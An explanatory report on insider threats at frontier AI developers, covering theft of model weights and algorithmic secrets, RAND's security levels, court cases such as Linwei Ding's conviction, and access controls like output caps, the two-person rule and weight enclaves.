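# Insider threats at AI developers: limiting employee access, testing integrity, and how far trustworthiness can be predicted

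## Who counts as an insider and what there is to steal

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation, such as an employee, contractor or partner, who could use that access to harm it, willingly or not. Banks, armed forces and intelligence services have long had to manage this risk. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, now face it too, because their staff work with files and ideas that competitors and foreign governments want. Computer security can limit what employees copy. Personnel security, which covers the vetting and supervision of trusted people, tries to keep those people trustworthy. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes personnel security as immature compared with cyber security, with many customary practices that rest on limited evidence.

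Martin and Mercer define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They extend the definition to AI systems by changing "person" to "entity". This definition works well for studying past cases, but a developer deciding who may open which files has to plan for everyone with access, since nobody knows in advance who will betray trust. These people can do more damage than equally skilled outsiders because they already have legitimate access, know how the organisation and its security work, and in some cases can give orders to others.

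### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why they are worth stealing. Estimates put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief still needs computing hardware, some technical skill, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

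A stolen copy also escapes the developer's control, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. The developer can no longer monitor the model's use, and the thief can remove trained-in refusals with some further training. How long the copy keeps its value depends on the thief's purpose. A state competing over economic or technical strength gets less value from it as newer models appear, although the theft may still save the state years. For someone who wants to use a dangerous capability once, the copy stays just as useful after better models appear elsewhere.

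Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as model designs, training recipes, ways of cleaning data and techniques for running a finished model efficiently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them. A recipient with the computing power, data and engineers to apply such a secret can use it to build better models, possibly over several generations, though the secret does not include a working model. A recipient without those resources could still sell the secret to someone who has them.

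For security, the practical difference between weights and algorithmic secrets is size. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a developer can restrict the channels through which they might leave and look for unusually large transfers. Some algorithmic secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences that an employee can memorize. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted gave the example of the attention mechanism, the central idea in the design of modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The most valuable secrets did not appear to be easier to defend than the others. The study therefore adds six routes that RAND's analysis of weights did not list, including former employees, who keep what they know, and elicitation, in which someone draws out information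 through apparently ordinary conversation.

### Kinds of insider and their motives

Some insiders steal on their own initiative, for money, for advantage in a new job or out of a grievance. Their motives are often hard to establish, even afterwards. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who became a spy, claimed he acted purely for money, but RAND notes that people who knew him suggested other motives as well.

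A recruited employee acts for somebody else and may not know for whom. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that competent recruiters build a story around beliefs that the target already holds. An employee who thinks that AI should be open to everyone meets an organisation that says it has the same aim. One who wants more transparency meets someone posing as a journalist, and one who fears that AI is advancing too fast hears of a scheme to slow it down. Strong convictions about AI can therefore help a recruiter, though an employer might take them as a sign of loyalty. Employers tend to conclude that committed staff would refuse because they imagine a stranger offering a large sum for the betrayal of everything the employee believes in.

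Sometimes no deception is necessary. Ana Montes spoke openly against American policy in Central America while she held a clerical job at the US Department of Justice. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and from 1985 to 2001 she passed it secrets from inside the US intelligence community.

Coercion can begin with threats against an employee or the employee's relatives. RAND cites accusations that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers who would not spy for it. A recruiter can also create leverage by asking for a harmless-looking favour, then a slightly larger one, and threatening to expose the employee once they hesitate. An employee who passed every check at hiring can end up complying with a request they would have refused had it come first.

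A planted candidate works for the adversary from the first day. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby as a student at Cambridge and directed him towards the most sensitive parts of the British state, and he rose to a senior post in MI6. This method is expensive because the adversary has to train someone good enough to win the job. But many employers select on similar criteria, so a state can send an agent it trained years earlier for some other purpose.

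Careless employees mean no harm, but they mishandle passwords, misconfigure servers or say too much at conferences. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to them. They matter even more for algorithmic secrets, because a few unguarded sentences may reveal the whole secret.

Senior insiders differ from other staff in what they can access and whom they can overrule. An executive may be able to approve an exception, or grant an outside party access that looks legitimate to everyone below them. RAND lists attacks carried out with the cooperation of some or all of an organisation's leaders. It recommends that staff at the more secure developers be able to report suspicions involving senior officials outside the company, for instance to the FBI.

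One person can pass through several of these categories. For example, a careless remark can attract a recruiter, and a favour that follows can later be used for blackmail. Martin and Mercer think the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state or an organised crime group. Recruitment may come years after hiring, so checks at entry can address only part of the danger.

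### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should withstand. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. RAND wrote only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and in 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach SL5.

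RAND's scheme first includes insiders at OC3, alongside large criminal groups. RAND put them together because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although an insider usually has far less money and hacking skill and far more access. SL2 therefore does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

RAND also estimated how likely an operation in each class would be to succeed using various methods. The table lists each class's resources and the estimates for three methods that work through people. RAND published the estimates as scores from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage ranges those scores stand for.

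| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Matching level | Bribes and cooperation | Extortion | Candidate placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Up to 20% (score 1) | Up to 20% (1) | Up to 20% (1) |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Up to 20% (1) | Up to 20% (1) | Up to 20% (1) |
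| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and more access | SL3 | 60–80% (4) | 60–80% (4) | Up to 20% (1) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | 60–80% (4) | 60–80% (4) | 40–60% (3) |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Over 80% (5) | Over 80% (5) | Over 80% (5) |

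A figure of 60–80 per cent for bribery is the chance that one operation, which can look for the most receptive person among many, obtains help that brings it closer to the weights. It does not mean that most employees would take a bribe. RAND counted such help as a success even if the attacker would need other methods to finish the theft. It assumed an average technology company with only SL1 protection, scored the most capable actor in each class, and included the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. Any one operation should be less likely to succeed against a better-defended developer, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of operations.

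The scores are also expert judgements from 2024, not rates calculated from known cases. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack methods, and the published scores are rounded summaries of their answers. Their opinions on human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets, varied widely, although they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A later workshop and follow-up interviews by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, with 20 experts, ranked human intelligence as the top threat to algorithmic secrets, but this ranking was also based on opinion. The ordering in the table probably deserves more confidence than the numbers. A well-funded criminal group can use bribery and extortion, whereas planting a candidate generally takes the resources of a state.

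### Would someone steal, could they, and would anyone notice?

Whether a person would steal depends on their character, motive and the pressure they are under. Permissions, software and locked doors determine whether they could, and detection depends on records and colleagues. A programme can do well on one of these and badly on another, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

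Nevo's arithmetic for Rodriguez and Harris shows why trust alone is a weak defence. If *n* people can each copy the weights, and each independently refrains with probability *r*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With 50 people, each 98 per cent likely to refrain, that chance is about 64 per cent. With ten people, it is about 18 per cent. To bring it down to 10 per cent with all 50, each would have to be about 99.8 per cent likely to refrain, and the employer would need an extraordinarily precise test of character to tell a 98 per cent person from a 99.8 per cent person. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, and real employees do not decide independently, since they share managers, grievances and sometimes recruiters, but giving fewer people access still lowers the risk.

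Limiting what employees can do avoids the need for such precision. If no employee can copy the weights alone, one dishonest employee is not enough to steal them. For this reason, RAND's recommendations from SL3 upwards restrict both how many people have access and what their tools let them extract. This approach works less well for algorithmic secrets. A developer can divide a project so that fewer people know all of it, but anyone who understands a method well enough to use it can also describe it to someone else.

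Copying a large file can leave a record in the company's systems, but a conversation over dinner doesn't, so the developer depends more on people to detect spoken leaks. Nevo argued that someone near a compromised employee usually suspects something, and that much therefore depends on whether the suspicion reaches anyone who can act on it.

### Three activities called "testing"

Security staff, psychologists and managers can mean quite different things by testing for insider risk. Personnel psychologists use the term "integrity test" for an honesty questionnaire, a written test that scores attitudes or traits linked to misconduct at work. It assesses indirectly, through a person's answers, whether they would steal.

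In a staged integrity test, the employer sets up a situation that gives an employee an opportunity to break a rule, or a duty to report something, and observes what the employee does. A mild, familiar example is a fake phishing email from the company's own security team. The result shows how one person behaved on one occasion, under whatever temptation the employer could stage.

In credentialed testing, a red team, a group that the developer engages to attack its own defences, receives an ordinary employee's access and tries to reach the weights or other protected material. RAND includes this in its SL3 measures. The exercise can show what an insider could take and whether the alarms would go off, but not whether any actual employee is honest.

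RAND's measures for SL4 include "occasional employee integrity testing", but RAND does not specify which kind of test it means. It says that the "predictive reliability of different integrity testing approaches is unclear" and that at least some forms have deterred misconduct by employees, but it cites no study for either statement. The remark about deterrence fits staged tests better than questionnaires completed at hiring, because an employee who knows that a test could come at any time has a continuing reason to follow the rules. Deterrence and prediction are separate benefits, since a testing programme might reduce theft across a whole workforce without being able to identify the employee who would steal.

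## Known insider cases at AI companies

Court papers and news reports document only a few insider cases at AI companies, and the evidence varies in quality. A jury has heard the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. xAI's case against one of its former engineers rests largely on the company's own account, and an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder has pleaded not guilty. In two older cases, people outside Meta and Mistral who had received copies of the companies' model weights leaked them.

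### Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job included improving the efficiency of GPUs, the chips most commonly used to train AI models, and this gave him access to confidential documents about the centres' hardware and software and the models they supported. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google limited the documents he later took to employees whose duties related to them, a group that included Ding. He had also signed a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct, and Google trained all its staff to protect its intellectual property.

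Ding took hardware and software designs rather than AI models. The jury found that the stolen secrets covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors put the total at more than two thousand pages. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

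Google used data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs certain transfers into and out of a company's network. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account. The PDFs presumably carried none of the original files' labels and could pass for an employee's own notes. Google's records of his network activity included the uploads, but investigators found them only after nineteen months. The table uses the dates in the indictment.

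| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Began uploading confidential files | Did not discover the uploads until December 2023 |
| 13 June 2022 | Began receiving emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock | Ding never disclosed the connection |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and, from December, met investors for Rongshu | Still unaware of his role there |
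| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan | Ding never disclosed it |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing | Learned of it five weeks later |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | Detected the upload |
| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave; signed a statement that he had deleted everything | Did not know about the earlier uploads |
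| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Unaware |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned by email | Received the resignation |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads |

Google's response was probably weakest on 8 December, when it knew that Ding had sent files to a personal account from China and obtained a signed assurance from him. A search of his network history that day would probably have exposed the other thousand files. Google found them when it ran that search three weeks later, only after hearing about the investor conference. Prosecutors showed at trial that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the statement.

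A colleague had also helped to hide Ding's absence. Camera footage from 4, 6 and 8 December showed the colleague scanning Ding's badge at his office while he was in China, and the colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google compared badge records with the locations of network log-ins to catch accounts that seemed to be in two places, so the scans gave that check false data. The colleague may not have known about the theft, but did know that Ding wanted to hide where he was.

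Some of the other warning signs are clearer in hindsight. According to The Wire China, Ding's lawyers argued that he was taking a common path for Silicon Valley entrepreneurs by planning a company while still employed, and that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. Many honest engineers are also interested in start-ups or spend long periods abroad. Hiding an executive post at another company and having someone fake one's attendance are much harder to explain innocently.

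In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which the Justice Department announced as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anybody.

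On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller puts the additional fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, which the judge considered too little, according to *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*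 (Hess, 2026).

On this record, Ding stole for his own business advantage, and a security team looking only for agents of a foreign government could have missed him. His uploads began about three weeks before the emails about the Rongshu job, although prosecutors said the company was already courting him by then. His sentence is short compared with the ten-year maximum for each theft count. A developer should not rely on criminal penalties to deter an employee who expects to make a fortune from a start-up.

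### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) contained claims for breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, violation of a California computer-access law and fraud. Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. He worked on components across all of xAI's technology, according to passages from the complaint in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. Such wide access is common in a young company with few engineers, and it meant that one person could take material from many projects.

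xAI alleges that Li uploaded proprietary data to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. He also left three days after selling roughly $7 million of company stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Employees sell stock for many reasons, so the sale alone would have been a poor warning sign. If xAI's dates are right, its security team had three days to detect the upload before Li resigned.

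xAI says that when it confronted Li, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. A written admission would be strong evidence, but the public account of it comes from the company that is suing him.

In September 2025, xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain proprietary information. xAI accused OpenAI of enticing Li and a second engineer to steal source code, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and, after xAI amended it in March, dismissed it again without allowing another amendment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she regarded questions about a candidate's past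 projects as routine in hiring. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took anything.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In the most recent case, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked at OpenAI as an engineer, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with installing a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations described below.

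According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room regularly covered unpublished research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with governments. Alfozan, who had joined in July 2025, was not authorised to enter the room or take part in meetings there.

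Prosecutors rely partly on camera footage that allegedly shows him near the room on several dates before the discovery. They say he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff allegedly found his unattended bag in another room, containing his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. The complaint also describes a chatbot account linked to his spouse, from which someone asked how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt a memory card. The Justice Department did not say it had charged the spouse.

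The alleged warning signs include internal searches. According to the complaint, Alfozan used a workplace tool before 28 September to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that he allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. It also reports that a Saudi royal with whom he was in regular contact had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. But employees look up rooms and calendars every day, so the searches might not have seemed suspicious to anyone who did not already have a reason to examine them.

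OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). But a recorder in an executive meeting room could pick up algorithmic secrets, and the person planting it would not need access to the research files. Former employees told AsiaOne that they were not surprised by the discovery and had long worried about wide internal access, including to a company-wide code repository.

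### Weights leaked by outside recipients

The known leaks of model weights happened differently. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters (weights), and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, an anonymous user on the message board 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download them. Meta had deliberately given copies to many people whom its own security did not cover, and once one copy was public, it had no practical way to recall the rest.

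The French developer Mistral had a smaller leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model available only as a paid service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. It carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model.

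Both leakers were insiders because they had authorised access to the weights, though neither needed to work for the developer or get past its internal controls. Vetting staff and restricting their laptops would not have prevented either leak, because the developer had already sent the weights outside the company.

### Stolen assets and undetected thefts

In the only proven theft among these cases, an employee stole chip and data-centre designs. xAI alleges that it lost proprietary data, and the OpenAI charge concerns an attempt to record conversations. No public case has established that an employee stole a frontier model's weights. This is somewhat reassuring, because the weights are so large that a competent security team has a fair chance of noticing the transfer. But a developer that noticed might not announce it, and a capable thief might interfere with the monitoring first.

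Known cases are a biased sample of all cases. Ding appeared on stage as the head of a rival company, and whoever planted the OpenAI recorder left an object that staff could find. A secret passed on in conversation would have left no such trace. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, because publicity can embarrass it in front of customers and investors. Prosecutors need evidence that will persuade a jury, which favours cases with copied documents over cases built on conversations.

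Known cases can give a distorted picture of which crimes are common, because some kinds are more likely than others to become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employees steal files to start companies and another ten pass secrets to a foreign intelligence service, and that each business theft has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public and each espionage case a 3 per cent chance. On average, three business thefts and 0.3 espionage cases would become public. The chance that no espionage case became public would be about 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰), even though the two crimes were equally common.

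The few public cases therefore cannot show how often theft occurs or which motive is most common. They are more useful for checking particular defences. For example, a developer can ask whether its own staff would have searched Ding's full upload history on 8 December or would have accepted his signature.

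## Limiting what any one employee can reach

Google's limits on who could open its files did not stop Linwei Ding, because his job gave him a legitimate need for the ones he took. A developer can restrict model weights more tightly, because most work on a model does not require anyone to read them. Employees can question a model, train it further and measure its behaviour through software that never gives them the weights. Many of RAND's controls on insiders let people use the weights without being able to copy them.

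### Six steps, in order

Some of these controls fail if the developer skips an earlier one, so the order matters.

The developer first lists every copy of the weights. RAND names five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run. Researchers may also have put copies on other servers for convenience. At SL2, RAND tolerates untracked copies inside the company's network if the security team regularly searches for any that break its storage rules. A thief can get around all the later steps by taking one forgotten copy from a poorly protected server.

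The developer then moves the weights to a few centrally managed locations, on machines that it does not share with less secure applications. From SL3, employees can no longer make their own copies. Each new copy, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

The third step is to remove direct read access to the weights, even for employees who work on them, because anyone who can read the whole file can also copy it. These employees then reach the weights only through an interface, which is software that accepts certain requests and returns certain results.

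Next, the developer sorts staff by the access they need. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a general guide to securing AI systems, recommends "least privilege", or giving each person only the access their work requires. Most employees need only the model's answers. Some researchers need to train the model further, fewer need to run their own code on the weights, and very few need to copy them. The developer can also use these groups to decide whom to vet most thoroughly.

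The fifth step is to require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. The interface is now the main barrier between an employee and the weights, so anyone who could change its code alone could remove that barrier. RAND warns that there must be no way around this rule, such as a "force submit" option or direct access to the underlying files.

Finally, the developer makes access expire. At SL3, everyone has to renew their permissions periodically. Employees who change projects often keep permissions they no longer use, and automatic expiry removes these unless somebody extends them.

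### Reviewed functions, capped output or an isolated room

RAND recommends three designs for the interface at SL3. A developer can offer different designs to different groups, but every route to every copy of the weights has to follow one of the three or an equally strong alternative.

Reviewed functions limit employees to operations that the security team has examined and found difficult to misuse. For ordinary use, a function takes in text and returns the model's output. For further training, RAND suggests two functions. One takes in the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other takes in gradients, which indicate how those results should change, and returns the matching gradients for the inputs. These let trusted researchers run many training experiments without seeing the weights.

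Deciding which functions are safe is difficult because even a limited function can expose the model's weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, an employee can call it repeatedly until they have them all. An engineer who can choose any loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, can design one whose value reveals the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes a related problem, in which someone combines individually approved operations to extract data. A reviewer who approves functions one at a time could miss such a combination. The paper suggests chips that run operations only in approved sequences, or larger operations that the security team has checked as a unit.

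The capped-output design lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can come out. RAND's example is a server with one channel that only accepts code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, about 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year. This design suits researchers whose work is too varied for a fixed list of functions.

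The isolated room is for the most flexible work. Engineers can read the weights freely and extract unlimited output, but only on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where no electronic devices may enter or leave. People can take out only what they remember or write on paper, which is negligible compared with terabytes of weights. RAND considers this promising but expensive and hard to extend to many people. It may also become harder to rule out hidden devices.

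RAND's ceilings for SL3 are 100 people with capped-output access, 50 with access to an isolated room and 20 who can copy the weights. RAND set these limits by judgement rather than calculation. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND answered that better interfaces ease the conflict. A hundred people who can extract only a little data may well be less dangerous than ten who can read the whole file.

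### Output caps and slow theft

A cap on output slows theft. If *n* people each have a monthly quota *q*, stealing a copy of size *S* takes them *S*/(*nq*) months. With RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month, one person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to steal a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model. Fifty people who pooled their quotas would need 20 months.

However, a thief may not need all 1,000 GB. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could copy a 4-bit version, which would still perform decently and take up only 250 GB. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", in which only some parts are active for each token. RAND thinks even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of 250 GB is about 63 GB. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is no more than a tenth of the stored size. Copying 100 GB would take one person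 about eight years, or 50 people two months.

If a cap limits total output to *C* per year, the theft takes *S*/*C* years, and the number of thieves no longer matters. RAND's example for SL3 is a cap below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 GB for this model. The table compares these limits with the caps RAND proposes for higher levels.

| Limit, for a 1 TB model | Output in a year | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
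|---|---|---|---|
| One person's quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 such quotas, with no total cap | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| Total cap of 1 per cent a year (SL3 example) | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| Total cap of 5 per cent a year, in hardware (SL4 example) | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| Total of 50 GB a month from an isolated network (SL5) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

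RAND's two examples for SL3 conflict for a model of this size. Fifty people using their full quotas could take out sixty times as much as the 1 per cent cap allows, and even one person who used a full quota every month would exceed it. A developer should therefore enforce the total first and divide it into personal shares. Split among 50 people, the cap of 10 GB a year comes to about 17 MB each per month. That is more than a person could read in a working month. RAND estimates that people cannot read more than about 100 bits per second, so someone who did nothing but read for 21 eight-hour days would get through less than 8 MB. Researchers who want to take out large recordings of a model's internal activity would reach the limit much sooner.

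The total cap also protects against one insider or outside hacker who takes over colleagues' accounts and uses their quotas without their knowledge. This is a more likely danger than 50 dishonest employees. With five accounts and no total cap, copying 100 GB would take 20 months.

At SL3, only the capped-output interface needs this limit, and software can enforce it, so somebody who can alter the software may be able to lift it. At SL4, RAND moves the limit into hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, and applies it to every continuous connection between the weights and the outside world. Its example limit is 5 per cent of the model's size a year, though it says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. For a 1 TB model, that averages about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem, or about 400 tokens a second at four bytes per token. That might be enough for a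 research group, but a popular public service would need far more.

The SL5 limit in the table is looser than the SL4 cap for a model of this size because RAND set the SL5 limit as a fixed number of gigabytes. That limit is also a backstop to stricter rules. Data should rarely leave the isolated network. When it does, several people have to review and approve it, and the storage devices they use can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

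Slowing a theft gives the developer more time to detect it. The stolen model may also lose value in the meantime, at least to a thief who wants to use it to compete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, training an equally good model at the end of a 20-month theft would take less than a fifth of the computing power needed at the start.

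### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, a dishonest employee needs either an accomplice or a careless colleague. Suppose again that each employee is 98 per cent likely not to steal, independently of the others. Among the 20 people who may copy weights under RAND's ceiling, the chance that at least one would steal is about 33 per cent. The chance that at least two would is about 6 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other, with each taking a serious risk by asking.

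The requester should not be able to choose the approver, since a thief would choose an accomplice or a friend who approves everything. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adapt advises organisations to consider rotating approval duty to make collusion harder. Approvers also need enough time and knowledge to refuse. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge did it as a favour, perhaps without knowing about any theft, and a busy engineer might approve a request for the same reason. Approvers may be especially reluctant to question an executive.

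At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface code and putting it into effect. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The delay gives other people time to see and block the change. Physical access is also stricter, with guards and electronic systems required to prevent any individual or pair from reaching the protected machines without further approval.

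At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, however senior or trusted they are. This makes it harder to attach a device or photograph a screen unnoticed. It also doubles the staff needed for even a small repair, so it is practical only if the developer has already reduced how often anyone has to work on the system in person.

### Weight enclaves

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard based on some of RAND's ideas for SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that has consulted government specialists and security staff from AI companies. The project wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

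It places the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Only work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training, running the model and studying its internal workings, happens in an enclave. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. They write it elsewhere, and it must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run on the weights. The larger network allows faster experimentation, including experiments that AI models write and run in confined environments without full human review.

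Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so stealing model weights should be slow even if every alarm fails. This works only if the weights are much larger than the results that people need to take out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by summarising results inside the enclave or sending out a model's answers without its written reasoning. They have not yet decided what the limits should be.

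The draft also applies the two-person rule to software and buildings. Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas that house the network, and they must escort anyone with a lower clearance.

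Engineers who maintain the machines may be able to read a computer's memory without using the researchers' interface. To prevent this, RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. RAND judged in 2024 that this was not ready for production use on AI chips, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the protection depended partly on the host computer's processor, and manufacturers did not claim that their protections resisted physical attacks.

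### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the model's weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Work on the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped its security team detect and respond to problems.

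Anthropic excluded the hardest insider cases, "sophisticated insiders", from the target for these protections. It defined them as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The two-person rule applies to these employees, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole would stop them. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against them.

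OpenAI has described similar measures. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic, undisclosed detection methods and a requirement that several people approve access to unreleased weights. Neither company gave the bandwidth figures that an outsider would need to calculate how long a theft would take.

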